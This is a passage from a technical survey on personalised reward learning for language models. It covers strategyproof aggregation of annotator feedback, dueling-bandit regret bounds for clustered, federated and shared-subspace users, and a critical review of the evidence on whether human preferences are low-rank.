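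The theorem applies to any method, so accurate rewards and annotator labels do not help. But the construction gives every response its own feature. If there were only one feature and annotators disagreed only about whether more or less of it was better, a majority vote would be strategyproof.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this special case to many features under the strong assumption that the average feature vectors of all available policies fill a box, so a policy can set each feature independently of the others. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate reward to each annotator and constructs the usual confidence sets. It then takes the median of the annotators' parameters for each feature and picks the policy with the best worst-case value over all medians that the sets allow.

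If the parameters are known exactly, the policy depends only on the sign of each median. An annotator who wants more of a feature when the median is negative is already above the median, so exaggerating does not change it, and claiming to want less can only make matters worse. Honesty is therefore optimal. With estimated parameters, errors can change a sign, and a misreport can gain at most a constant times

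κₘ √( (d + log(M/δ))/n ).

Here κₘ is the coverage coefficient of the policy that annotator m's data cover worst. Most suboptimality bounds need good coverage only of the best policy, but a misreport could lead to any policy.

### What the median gives up

If everyone is honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the suboptimality by a constant times

√( d log(M/δ)/M ) + MΛ √( (d + log(M/δ))/n ).

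The first term is meant to cover the difference between the median and the average. The second comes from estimation error and is multiplied by M, so recruiting more annotators makes the bound worse unless each also supplies many more comparisons. If we ignore logarithms and set Λ and all constants to 1, the first term is 0.1 with ten features and 1,000 annotators, but reducing the second to 0.1 would take a billion comparisons from each annotator. The factor M is probably an artifact of the proof, because a median never moves by more than the largest individual error. A sharper argument could replace M with a factor that depends on the number of features.

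A more serious problem is that the proof of the first term in effect assumes that the population's median and mean are equal, as they are in a symmetric distribution. In the earlier 60/40 example, the parameter for one feature could be +2 for the majority and −4 for the minority. The median is then +2 and the mean is −0.4, so the method would follow the majority and lose average reward even with unlimited annotators and data. This happens because the median prevents manipulation by ignoring exaggerated preferences, and so also ignores preferences that really are strong.

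The box assumption is also hard to satisfy for language models, because a response cannot be both very short and very detailed. The method does not combine easily with a shared subspace either. The joint fit determines the heads only up to a rotation, and the median of each coefficient depends on the rotation chosen. A misreport could also tilt the estimated subspace and so affect other annotators' rewards, which cannot happen with separate fits.

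In response to this work, Zhong and colleagues limit their theorems to honest feedback and treat incentives as a separate problem.

### Charging annotators for their influence

The impossibility theorem covers only methods without payments, so adding payments is another way to avoid it. Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the harm their participation does to others. Their version requires annotators to report probabilities instead of choices.

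The paper begins with an example of manipulation. One annotator assigns two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while everyone else assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The developer combines the reports by taking the lowest probability for each answer and rescaling, so truthful reports give ⅓ and ⅔. If the first annotator instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which is what that annotator believes.

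To prevent this, the mechanism selects the combined opinion P̄ with the smallest total distance from all the reports P₁, …, P_M. Annotator m then pays

∑_(j≠m) D(Pⱼ,P̄) − min_P ∑_(j≠m) D(Pⱼ,P),

where D now stands for the chosen measure of distance. (The printed formula has annotator m's own report inside the sums, which appears to be a slip.) The payment is the amount by which including annotator m moves the result away from what the others reported.

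The annotator's total cost is this payment plus the distance between the result and their true opinion. Apart from a term that they cannot influence, this cost equals the total distance that the mechanism minimises when they report honestly, so no other report can lower it. For example, suppose distance is the squared difference in the probability of the first answer, two annotators report 0.2, and a third believes 0.8. If the third annotator reports honestly, the result is 0.4, their distance is 0.16 and their payment is 0.08, for a total cost of 0.24. Reporting 1 moves the result to 0.47 but raises their total cost to 0.25.

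With suitable distances, this mechanism produces the same combined opinions as the rules that Park and colleagues propose for honest annotators, so getting annotators to be honest does not require a different way of combining their opinions.

However, the mechanism cannot use ordinary comparisons, because a single choice does not reveal a probability. It also needs annotator labels, since the developer must know whom to charge. The model assumes that annotators value money and influence on a common scale, and that they care about the combined opinion on each question, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they care about the final policy.

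Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could adjust annotators' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical, so they developed a method without them.

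## Learning online from many users by pairwise comparison

Most methods so far learn from a fixed dataset, so their accuracy depends on which responses the data happen to cover. A deployed system can instead choose which responses to compare, and learn from each user's answer before it serves the next user. Its mistakes then affect the users who make the comparisons, so the theory bounds the total reward they lose while the system learns. Pooling similar users lowers this bound, but existing results for comparisons either assume clusters of identical users or absorb the number of features into a constant.

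### Regret in a dueling bandit

The standard model is the dueling bandit. (A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one in which the learner sees outcomes only for the options it tries.) In each round, a user arrives with a prompt s, the system shows two responses a₁ and a₀ from a list, and the user picks one. The regret of the round is

2R(s,a⋆) − R(s,a₁) − R(s,a₀),

where a⋆ is the best response on the list for that user. Total regret is the sum over all N rounds, since each round yields one comparison. It stops growing only if both responses are as good as the best one. A system that is sure of the best response would show it twice and learn nothing from the choice, so every informative comparison risks some regret.

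*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) traces this line of work from Yue and colleagues (2012) to Bengs and colleagues (2022), who bounded the regret for one user with a linear reward. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is of order d√N/γ, where γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic curve, so the average regret per round is of order d/(γ√N). The offline bound has the same form when the coverage coefficient is about √d, which a well-designed dataset roughly achieves for all responses at once. A later refinement replaces N with the sum of the variances of the choices, so rounds with near-certain outcomes add little to the bound.

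A pessimistic policy avoids responses that the data do not cover, but an online learner usually gives them a bonus because it can find out whether they are good by trying them.

### Finding clusters while serving users

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits*, assume that M users fall into K clusters and that everyone in a cluster has the same parameter vector. The algorithm does not know the clusters or how many there are. It keeps a graph with one node per user, and at the start an edge connects every pair. Each round has four steps:

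1. Find everyone whom a chain of edges links to the current user, and fit one parameter vector θ̂ to all their comparisons by regularised maximum likelihood.
2. Show the response a₁ with the highest estimated reward. As the second response, show the one that maximises ⟨θ̂,φ(s,a)⟩ + (β/γ)‖φ(s,a) − φ(s,a₁)‖_(V⁻¹).
3. Observe the choice and refit the current user's own parameter vector to that user's comparisons alone.
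4. Delete the edge to any other user whose own estimate differs from the current user's by more than the sum of their two confidence radii.

In step 2, V is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the group's comparisons, and β is of order √d up to logarithmic factors. The bonus is large when the second response differs from the first in a direction that the group's comparisons have rarely covered.

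The deletion rule protects against the spurious clusters that noise can produce when an algorithm must sort people into a fixed number of groups. With high probability, the estimates for two users with the same reward never differ by more than their confidence radii allow. Users with different rewards may share an estimate for a while, but the radii shrink with each new comparison until the algorithm has deleted the edges between their clusters.

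### The price of finding the clusters

Let Δ be the smallest distance between the parameter vectors of two clusters, and let ω measure how much the available responses vary in their least variable direction. Wang and colleagues bound the expected regret by a constant times

M ( d/(γ²ωΔ²) + 1/ω² ) log N + (d/γ)√(KN).

The first part of the bound covers the loss incurred while finding the clusters. After nₘ comparisons, user m's confidence radius is about √(d/(ωnₘ))/γ, up to logarithmic factors. It falls well below Δ once nₘ is of order d/(γ²ωΔ²). All M users must reach this point, and the bound allows for a large loss in every round until they do.

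The second part is the regret once the clusters are known. A cluster that receives N_k rounds behaves like one user and has regret of order d√N_k/γ. The sum over clusters is largest when each receives the same number of rounds, which gives d√(KN)/γ. If the system learned about each user separately, the same calculation with M in place of K would give d√(MN)/γ. For 200 users in five clusters, clustering therefore lowers the main term by a factor of √40, or about 6.3.

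The table includes both parts for that example. It assumes 20 features, parameter and feature vectors of length at most 1, and Δ = 1, which give a curvature γ of 0.105. The d eigenvalues that determine ω sum to at most 1, so the table uses the most favourable value, ω = 1/20. It sets all constants to 1 and reports regret in millions.

| Rounds (N) | Comparisons per user | Finding clusters | Main term | Total | Separate learning |
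|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 500,000 | 135 | 4 | 139 | 27 |
| 10¹⁰ | 50 million | 169 | 43 | 212 | 269 |
| 10¹² | 5 billion | 203 | 426 | 629 | 2,694 |

Clustering improves the bound only after about 26 million comparisons per user. The term for finding the clusters grows only logarithmically with N, so it does not affect the rate, but it is the largest term at any realistic scale. If the clusters were only 0.1 apart, the leading part of this term would be 100 times larger.

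The algorithm does much better than this in experiments. Wang and colleagues simulated 200 users with 20 features and 20 responses per round. Clustering users gave clearly lower regret than learning each user separately, and regret was lower with two clusters than with five. Results were similar with features from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. A neural network version also beat its counterpart without clustering when rewards were the square of a linear function. But they built the clusters into every experiment, so the results do not show whether real users form clusters.

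The theorem also assumes that users arrive at random with equal probability and that every list of responses comes from the same distribution, which again excludes users who write their own prompts. The features of individual responses must vary in every direction, but the estimates depend on the difference between the two responses shown. A system that has learned to show two nearly identical good responses therefore gains almost no further information, however varied the list is.

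Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, raise a related objection, that dependence between the two responses in a pair can distort coverage. They cluster users from fixed data without assuming coverage, and they reverse the graph rule by starting with no edges and connecting two users only if their estimates are close even after allowing for uncertainty. Under the original rule, a user with little data would stay connected to everyone, and no further comparisons would arrive offline to correct this.

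The reversed rule leaves out the users who most need help. Under the theorem's conditions, a user with fewer comparisons than features has a confidence radius of at least 7. Two parameter vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart, so no useful threshold would connect such a user to anyone.

Liu and colleagues therefore also let the system ask the user for extra comparisons. The system picks the pair whose feature difference lies furthest in the directions that the pooled data cover worst. If the existing data miss only a few directions, one such comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones. In experiments with 500 extra comparisons, choosing them this way lowered suboptimality by about 58% compared with choosing them at random.

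### Exchanging gradients instead of comparisons

Users may want the system to learn from all of them without handing over their data. With numerical scores, a server can compute the least-squares estimate from just two sums, of xxᵀ and of yx, added up across users. The logistic fit used for pairwise comparisons can't be computed from such sums. In *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each user's device computes the gradient of its own loss, and the server adds the gradients and takes a step towards the joint estimate.

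All M users have the same reward in this model. If each makes n comparisons and the server repeats the exchange until the fit converges, Huang and colleagues bound the total regret by order Md + d√n/γ. The second term appears to lack a factor of √M. A single learner could simulate all the devices in turn over N = Mn rounds, and its worst-case regret in a linear bandit must be at least of order √N. The clustering bound with K = 1 also gives d√(Mn)/γ. With this correction, the average user's regret still falls as more people join, but as 1/√M instead of 1/M.

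A second version exchanges only one gradient per round but has a weaker bound. In simulations with 50 to 150 users and five features, both versions performed better than separate learning, and larger groups had lower regret per user.

Storing the comparisons on the device does not make them private. In the version that uses fewer resources, each device sends the matrix xxᵀ for its latest comparison together with the gradient of the loss on that comparison. The gradient points from the chosen response's features to the rejected one's, and the matrix gives the distance between them. The server can therefore reconstruct the feature difference exactly and tell which response the user preferred. Keeping the comparisons private would require adding noise, as in differential privacy.

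### Learning a shared subspace online

Clusters are a special case of a shared subspace, since K parameter vectors span at most K dimensions. A method that learns the subspace could also serve people with different mixtures of the same tastes. *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen and Wang, 2024) studies learning a shared subspace from comparisons. It describes the problem as a dueling bandit, but the pairs come from fixed distributions and the learner chooses only how many comparisons each user makes. The paper bounds the number of comparisons needed for a good policy, not the regret during learning.

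They assume that a target user's parameter vector is a weighted sum of the other users' vectors, with weights wₘ. Half of the comparisons go to users in proportion to |wₘ|, and the other half go to everyone equally. To reach a suboptimality of ε, the other users must supply a total of order

Λ² (∑ₘ |wₘ|)² r(d + M)/ε²

comparisons, where Λ is the coverage coefficient. The factor r(d + M) is the parameter count of the joint model. With equal sampling, M∑ₘwₘ² replaces (∑ₘ|wₘ|)². If the target is the average of 10 out of 1,000 users, these factors are 100 and 1, so uneven sampling needs 100 times fewer comparisons.

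The target user must supply on the order of Λ²r/ε² comparisons instead of Λ²d/ε². However, when the weights are unknown, the algorithm must first estimate them, which requires fitting all d of the target's coefficients to the target's own comparisons. The number of comparisons needed for this stage depends on d but not on ε, so the saving applies to people who want high accuracy but not to those who can give only a few answers.

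For regret, the closest result concerns numerical feedback. Yang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Algorithms for Linear Bandits with Shared Representation*, let the learner choose any action vector of length at most 1 and observe the reward plus noise. With M users and n rounds each, they bound the total regret by order

d√(rN) + r√(MN),

up to logarithmic factors, and this matches a known lower bound. The second term is the regret of learning M heads in a known subspace. *Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) gives the same figure for a known subspace when the learner meets users one after another. In that setting, the learner must also decide with which users to spend extra effort on exploring the subspace.

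The algorithm of Yang and colleagues first tries random actions for E rounds with each user, averages each user's actions weighted by their rewards, and takes the r leading singular vectors of the matrix of averages. It then explores only those r directions to estimate the heads. For all remaining rounds, it plays the action it estimates to be best for each user.

The first term of the bound comes from choosing E to balance the reward lost during exploration against the reward lost afterwards. Exploration loses about ME. If the subspace is well represented, the squared subspace error after exploration is of order d²r/(ME). This is the earlier rate dr/N with ME in place of N and an extra factor of d, because a random action of length 1 has coordinates of size about 1/√d. An action slightly off the best direction loses reward in proportion to the square of the error, so the remaining rounds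 lose about nd²r/E in total. The two losses are equal at E = d√(rn/M), where each is d√(rN).

With d = 4,096 and r = 8, a learner that treats users separately needs about 17 million rounds per user before the bound on regret per round falls below 1. Sharing across users lowers this to about 140,000 rounds per user with 1,000 users and 2,000 with 100,000 users. If the subspace were known, 64 rounds would be enough.

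No comparable bound seems to exist for pairwise choices. Such a bound would contain some power of 1/γ unless a better design avoided it. Regret would also count both responses shown in each round, so a round would add no regret only if the learner showed the best response twice.

The third change concerns the estimator. When feature differences are random and equally likely to point in any direction, the average of chosen minus rejected features points along the user's parameter vector, by the same symmetry as with Gaussian features. An online learner could choose such differences and avoid the restriction that limited the spectral methods. But a language model cannot produce a response for every point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so this freedom is mostly theoretical.

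### One response for all users

Personal responses keep the loss from exploration small, because a response that suits one user need not suit anyone else. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) studies a system that must make the same decision for everyone, such as choosing the music in a shared office. In each round, all M users compare the same two options. A user's score for an option is twice the probability that it beats that user's favourite, so the favourite scores 1. The system maximises the product of the users' average scores, which is the Nash criterion. These scores avoid the arbitrary constant c₀ of the offline version, but they still depend on how consistently each user chooses.

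Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that the worst-case regret over N rounds is at least of order N^(2/3) times the cube root of the number of users or options, whichever is smaller. To score an option for one user, the system must compare it with that user's favourite. But the favourite may score close to zero with everyone else, which makes the product of all users' scores close to zero too. If the system spends E rounds on such comparisons, it loses about E while exploring and about N/√E afterwards, so the total loss is smallest when E is about N^(2/3). For a million rounds, N^(2/3) is 10,000, while √N is 1,000. Their two algorithms match the lower bound's dependence on N up to logarithmic factors.

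### Can regret stop growing?

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. It uses the reward model of Park and colleagues, in which each user has a personal head on a shared representation. The learner is greedy, with no exploration bonus. After every choice, it refits the representation and all heads by maximum likelihood, then samples responses from the starting model's distribution reweighted by e^(ηR̂), where R̂ is the fitted reward and η is a constant.

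Kang assumes compactness, meaning that the permitted parameters form a closed and bounded set and that rewards vary continuously with them. Kang also assumes a reward gap, meaning that under every permitted model, each user's best response to almost every prompt has a reward higher than any other response's by at least a fixed amount. Near-copies of the best response would break this condition unless the developer treats them as the same response.

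The third condition is decision-relevant diversity. Unlike the diversity condition for fixed datasets, it requires the users' heads to cover only those directions of the shared subspace that can change somebody's best response. Suppose a wrong model has nearly the right heads but an error g(s,a) in its representation, and this error leads to worse recommendations. If all users are equally common, the quantity

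(1/M) ∑ₘ E⟨αₘ, g(s,a)⟩²

must stay above a positive constant for all such models, where αₘ is user m's true head. It is the average squared change in the users' rewards that the error causes. An error in how the model represents humour, for example, would violate the condition if it changed recommendations but left everyone's predicted rewards almost the same.

Kang states that, given compactness and a reward gap, this condition is necessary and sufficient for bounded regret. If it fails, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically in N.

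The claim that the condition is sufficient fits the rest of the theory, but the claim that it is necessary appears to add nothing, because compactness and the reward gap already imply the condition. A wrong model with nearly the right heads, whose error barely affects any user's rewards, predicts nearly the right reward for every user on the average response. Compactness extends this to every response. Since the best response's reward exceeds every other response's reward by a fixed amount, nearly correct rewards produce exactly the correct recommendations. The model therefore causes no regret and cannot violate the condition. Kang's offline theorem is consistent with this, since it assumes only compactness and the gap.

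Diversity still matters for newcomers, who may care about a direction that no current user does.

In Kang's simulation with 10 users and 10 shared features, the regret levelled off well before 200,000 rounds. The simulation did not include a population without diversity, so it tests only whether diversity is sufficient for the regret to level off, not whether it is necessary.

### Fixed gaps and worst-case gaps

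In the offline setting, Kang shows that the number of comparisons needed for an expected loss of ε grows only like log(1/ε). The earlier bounds of order √(1/n) imply growth like 1/ε², and the matching lower bounds show that no method can do better in general. Both results can hold because they treat the reward gap differently.

A learner sees n choices between two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, and recommends the one chosen more often. If that is the worse response, the learner loses Δ. The table shows the expected loss.

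| Reward gap | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | negligible |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Worst gap for that n | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

For any fixed gap, the loss eventually falls exponentially, which gives the log(1/ε) rate. But the worst gap shrinks with n, as about 1.5/√n, so the values in the last row fall only as 1/√n. The lower bounds for one annotator and for a shared subspace use gaps that shrink at this rate, whereas Kang fixes the smallest gap before the data arrive.

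The fast rate may therefore begin only after a very large number of comparisons. In Kang's offline bound, the time scale depends on the smallest increase in expected log-loss among models that make worse recommendations. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and this increase is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 in small reward gaps. For the joint model with 4,096 features, 1,000 users and r = 8, the bound requires at least 380 billion comparisons before it guarantees anything. After that, each tenfold reduction in the loss takes only another 21 million comparisons.

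Kang's online regret also differs from dueling-bandit regret because it evaluates the single response that the fitted reward ranks highest, not the two responses that users see. The learner keeps sampling worse responses forever, which supplies new information without adding to Kang's regret. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, their reward gap is 1, and η = 1. Even with a perfect reward estimate, each sampled response is the worse one 27% of the time. Kang's regret is then zero, while the dueling-bandit regret grows by 0.54 per round on average.

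## Whether human preference data has low-rank structure

The error bounds are useful only if people's rewards lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and there is still little evidence about whether they do. The clearest support comes from simulated users whose preferences were constructed to be low-dimensional. On real people's choices, low-rank models outperformed a single common reward in one study but did worse in another that used the same source of data.

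### What would count as evidence

The low-rank assumption has two parts. People's rewards must differ in more than scale, since otherwise one dimension would be enough. A few dimensions must also account for most of the differences. Three findings on real choices would together support this:

- As the analyst raises the rank r of the fitted model, its accuracy on held-out choices improves at first and then levels off at a small r.
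- The eigenvalues of the annotators' fitted parameters fall steeply after the first few.
- The low-rank model predicts choices better than the best single reward trained on the same data.

The last finding alone would show only that people differ, because a model with many dimensions could also beat a single reward shared by all annotators. The first two findings can result from scarce data even if the true rank is high.

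### Why scarce data makes the fitted rank small

Suppose an analyst knows the directions in which people's rewards can vary and must decide how many to include. Let λ be the average squared component of people's parameter vectors along one direction. Leaving that direction out adds λ to the mean squared error. Including it requires estimating another coefficient for each person, which adds about 5/n if feature differences are standard Gaussian and parameter vectors have length 1. So including the direction improves predictions only if λ is above 5/n. The values of λ sum to 1, so at most n/5 directions can meet this condition.

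That limit is eight directions with 40 comparisons per person, four directions with 22 comparisons, and none with 4 comparisons. If people's rewards varied equally in 100 directions, each λ would be 0.01, and including them would help only with more than 500 comparisons per person. With less data, cross-validation would favour a very small model, just as it would if the true rank were small. Having to learn the directions as well raises the threshold. A penalty on uncertain coefficients lets weak directions help a little, but the gain from each is only λ²/(λ + 5/n), or 0.0004 for λ = 0.01 and n = 22.

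The design of a dataset can also hide disagreement. If only one person judges each pair of responses, a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair has a single entry in every column. A rank-one model that gives everyone the same reward can then fit all the choices perfectly, provided it can assign any reward gap to any pair. Fixed features help because people who judge different pairs may still respond differently to the same feature, but any conclusion about rank then depends on the choice of features.

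This problem affects PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that the way PRISM was collected prevents overlap between users and prompts.

### LoRe on human and simulated choices

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models each person's reward as a weighted average of r learned rewards, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, as in *PAL*. Each learned reward is a linear function of 4,096 frozen features from a pretrained reward model, so d is the same as in the running example. This is the shared-subspace model with restricted heads. LoRe fits the rewards and weights jointly by maximum likelihood, and for a new person it fits only the weights.

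The human data came from PRISM and from TL;DR, the collection of Reddit summaries used in several earlier experiments. Bose and colleagues also simulated users with PersonalLLM. In each case, half the users supplied training data and the other half were treated as newcomers. The table shows average accuracy over both halves.

| Data | People | Comparisons per training person | One common reward | LoRe | Gain (points) |
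|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse (simulated) | 2,000 | 45 | 86.4% | 93.8% | 7.4 |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform (simulated) | 2,000 | 45 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 2.8 |
| TL;DR (human) | 40 | 100 | 60.0% | 65.6% | 5.6 |
| TL;DR (human) | 40 | 150 | 63.7% | 66.5% | 2.8 |
| PRISM (human) | 1,286 | 3.8 | 62.5% | 71.0% | 8.5 |

LoRe improved on the common reward in every case, and the standard deviations over 20 random splits were only about one percentage point. But the largest gain came on PRISM, where each person supplied fewer than four comparisons. So few comparisons can hardly determine a person's weights, so most of the gain probably came from better rewards for everyone.

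The common reward was also a weak baseline on the human data, because it had 4,096 coefficients but only 2,000 to 3,000 training comparisons. By Cover's threshold, a model with that many coefficients can usually fit even coin-flip labels perfectly on so few comparisons. LoRe had even more parameters, at least 9,478 on PRISM, so part of its advantage may come from constraints and training that limit overfitting. On TL;DR, LoRe's gain over the common reward halved when each worker supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, because the common reward improved faster. Each worker had about 2,000 training comparisons available, so a much stronger test was possible.

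A useful control would be to give every newcomer the same average weights. If accuracy on PRISM stayed near 71%, personal differences would explain little of the gain. They do seem to explain some of it, since Bose and colleagues found that accuracy for newcomers rose steadily as the newcomers supplied more comparisons.

The experiments do not show the rank of human preferences. Bose and colleagues chose r between 2 and 50 by cross-validation, but they report neither the chosen values nor how accuracy changed with r.

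### Reward factorisation and role-played users

Shenfeld and colleagues use nearly the same model, but a neural network computes the r base rewards and the weights can take any value. Training starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of people and response pairs, then maximises the likelihood with a penalty on large weights. Without this starting point, results varied much more between training runs. For each new person, the method chooses the comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about their weights. Fifteen such comparisons worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

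The starting decomposition needs many people to judge the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce the labels. In their first dataset, each simulated user has two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour. Each attribute has two opposite traits, and the dataset includes all 84 possible users. After 20 answers from a new user, an AI judge preferred the personalised response to the original model's response 85% of the time, compared with 80% and 61% for two earlier methods.

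The labels in the second dataset are GPT-4o's predictions of which responses real PRISM participants would prefer, based on their written profiles. Accuracy levelled off at about six base rewards, where the eigenvalues of the table also bent. This result comes closest to the first two kinds of evidence, but the labels reflect the choices of GPT-4o, which may rely on a few criteria even if the participants do not.

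Each new user in that experiment supplied 40 comparisons, which by the earlier calculation would support at most about eight equally strong directions. The levelling-off could therefore reflect the amount of data. The bend in the eigenvalues is better evidence because it comes from the whole table rather than from each new user's 40 comparisons. But only about 3% of the table contained labels, and directions weaker than the sampling noise would not stand out.

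Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteer graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to reveal their preferences, then 15 between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalised revision of it. They preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Some volunteers chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

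This shows that base rewards learned from simulated users can be useful to real people. However, the standard responses were not edited a second time, and a second edit might improve a response for anybody. Revising responses to suit a different volunteer would have separated this effect from that of personalization. The study also used a single set of base rewards, so it provides no evidence about how many dimensions the volunteers' preferences have.

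### Simulated users and real disagreement

Many simulated populations satisfy the low-rank assumption automatically. A PersonalLLM user scores responses by a weighted sum of ten reward models, so the users' rewards have a rank of at most ten, however many users there are. If the 84 role-played users follow their instructions additively, their preferences have at most seven dimensions. Those users also satisfy the diversity condition perfectly, because every attribute matters to the same number of them and its two opposite traits are equally common.

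Synthetic data can test whether an algorithm finds a shared subspace when one exists, but not whether people's rewards have one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025, *When Personalization Meets Reality*) accept synthetic data for comparing algorithms, but note that simulated users are perfectly consistent while people are not. They also measured how much annotators disagree in three datasets, two of them simulated. In one of these two, P-SOUPS, the simulated users have opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style.

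| | P-SOUPS (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (five human workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Agreement with the majority, lowest to highest user | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |

One PersonalLLM user disagrees with the majority two thirds of the time. No TL;DR worker comes close to that, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the TL;DR data leaves limited room for personalisation. That room is the gap between the accuracy of a common reward and the consistency of each person's own choices. They think human consistency probably does not exceed 90%, while the majority vote already matches about 85% of the workers' choices. (That figure is somewhat flattering, because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority.)

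The remaining disagreement may come from close calls and occasional errors, mostly the former, rather than from different values. Suppose all five workers judged every pair behind these figures and had the same reward. If 43% of pairs were effectively coin flips and each worker chose the better response 96.5% of the time on the rest, 50% of pairs would show some disagreement and 28% would split three to two, close to the observed 49% and 27%. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask the same people to judge the same pairs again.

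Worker vectors fitted to TL;DR also look unstable. Shashidhar and colleagues, whose two group rewards barely improved on a pooled one, fitted vectors for 21 workers twice, first with 8 dimensions and then with 16. None of the pairs they list as most similar in the first fit appears in their list for the second. The highest similarity in the first fit was 0.80, a level that about one of the 210 pairs would reach if the vectors were random.

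### Components that describe responses, not people

Some researchers look for the dimensions of preference in pooled comparisons, without using annotator identities. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each comparison they computed z, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and then treated each principal component of these differences as a separate reward.

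These components contain almost no information about anybody's preferences. Principal component analysis uses the average of zzᵀ, and reversing a choice changes z to −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged. The choices affect the result only through the average of z, which the method subtracts first. The components therefore describe how the responses in a pair tend to differ. If paired responses often differ in humour, humour may appear as a component even if everyone likes it equally.

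The components can still be useful for predicting preferences. Luo and colleagues weighted 100 components using five labelled examples of a quality such as humour or scientific rigour. With features from a small reward model, the weighted combination predicted 90.0% of preferences on average, compared with 71.4% for a single trained reward. But 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to reweight. Accuracy kept rising until around 100 components, far more than the six or eight in reward factorisation. The experiment treated each quality as a user, so it did not measure differences between people.

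In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) described preferences in words instead of features. They used GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and grouped the resulting 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the data covered more than 89% of the reasons. Clarity was a reason in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

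To check the explanations, they showed 50 people some of the choices and asked why someone might have made them. These people selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time, so the categories seem to cover the reasons people recognise.

The 89% is a share of the distinct reasons, although Vodrahalli and colleagues describe it as a share of the variation across individuals. They did not fit a reward for each person. There could be 21 categories of reasons even if everyone valued clarity, thoroughness and accuracy in the same proportions, in which case people's rewards would have rank one.

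The analysis does show that preferences vary by topic. Humour and engagement hardly mattered for questions about computer science but mattered more for the arts. If everyone shares this pattern, it adds nothing to the rank, because the features of a response already depend on the prompt. The rank rises if people differ in what they want for each topic, for example if one person wants short answers about code and long ones about history and another wants the reverse. With 21 categories and 21 topics, people could differ in as many as 441 directions.

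Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, make the related objection that existing personalised rewards reduce scenario-specific preferences to a small, fixed set of principles. Other recent work keeps the shared base rewards but tries to estimate the personal weights more reliably. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each person's weights separately and ignoring the uncertainty in them. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also warns that rewards learned from little feedback per person tend to overfit. Better weight estimates would make a test of the low-rank assumption more sensitive, but the assumption would still need testing.

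### When one common reward predicts better

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several personalised methods with common rewards on the same network. The table shows how accurately each predicted newcomers' held-out choices. The two common rewards differ only in how they score a response. One uses the network's output at the last token (word or word fragment), and the other averages the output over all tokens.

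| Method | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Common reward, last token | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| Common reward, average over tokens | 38.7% | 62.1% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 66.0% |
| *PAL* | 87.0% | 70.7% |
| Reward factorisation | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Separate small network per person | 76.8% | 52.8% |

On PRISM, the last-token reward had the highest accuracy. Its lead over reward factorisation is within the reported margins of error, but those margins don't easily account for its 12-point lead over LoRe. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal, since LoRe, PAL and reward factorisation would all have looked successful against the reward averaged over tokens.

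Bose and colleagues found the opposite on PRISM, where LoRe beat the common reward by 8.5 points. They trained linear rewards on frozen features with about 2,500 comparisons, while Rezk and colleagues used about 27,000 and also adapted the network. The two papers split the data differently, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. But their results fit the suspicion that Bose and colleagues' common reward had too little training data.

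The PRISM result does not rule out low-rank structure in preferences. A common reward could predict better simply because the personal weights are too noisy. Each newcomer had 14.5 comparisons on average, including those held out for testing. Even if all of them went into the fit and the true eight-dimensional subspace were known, the error in the personal weights would be about √(5 × 8/14.5) = 1.7, larger than the parameter vector.

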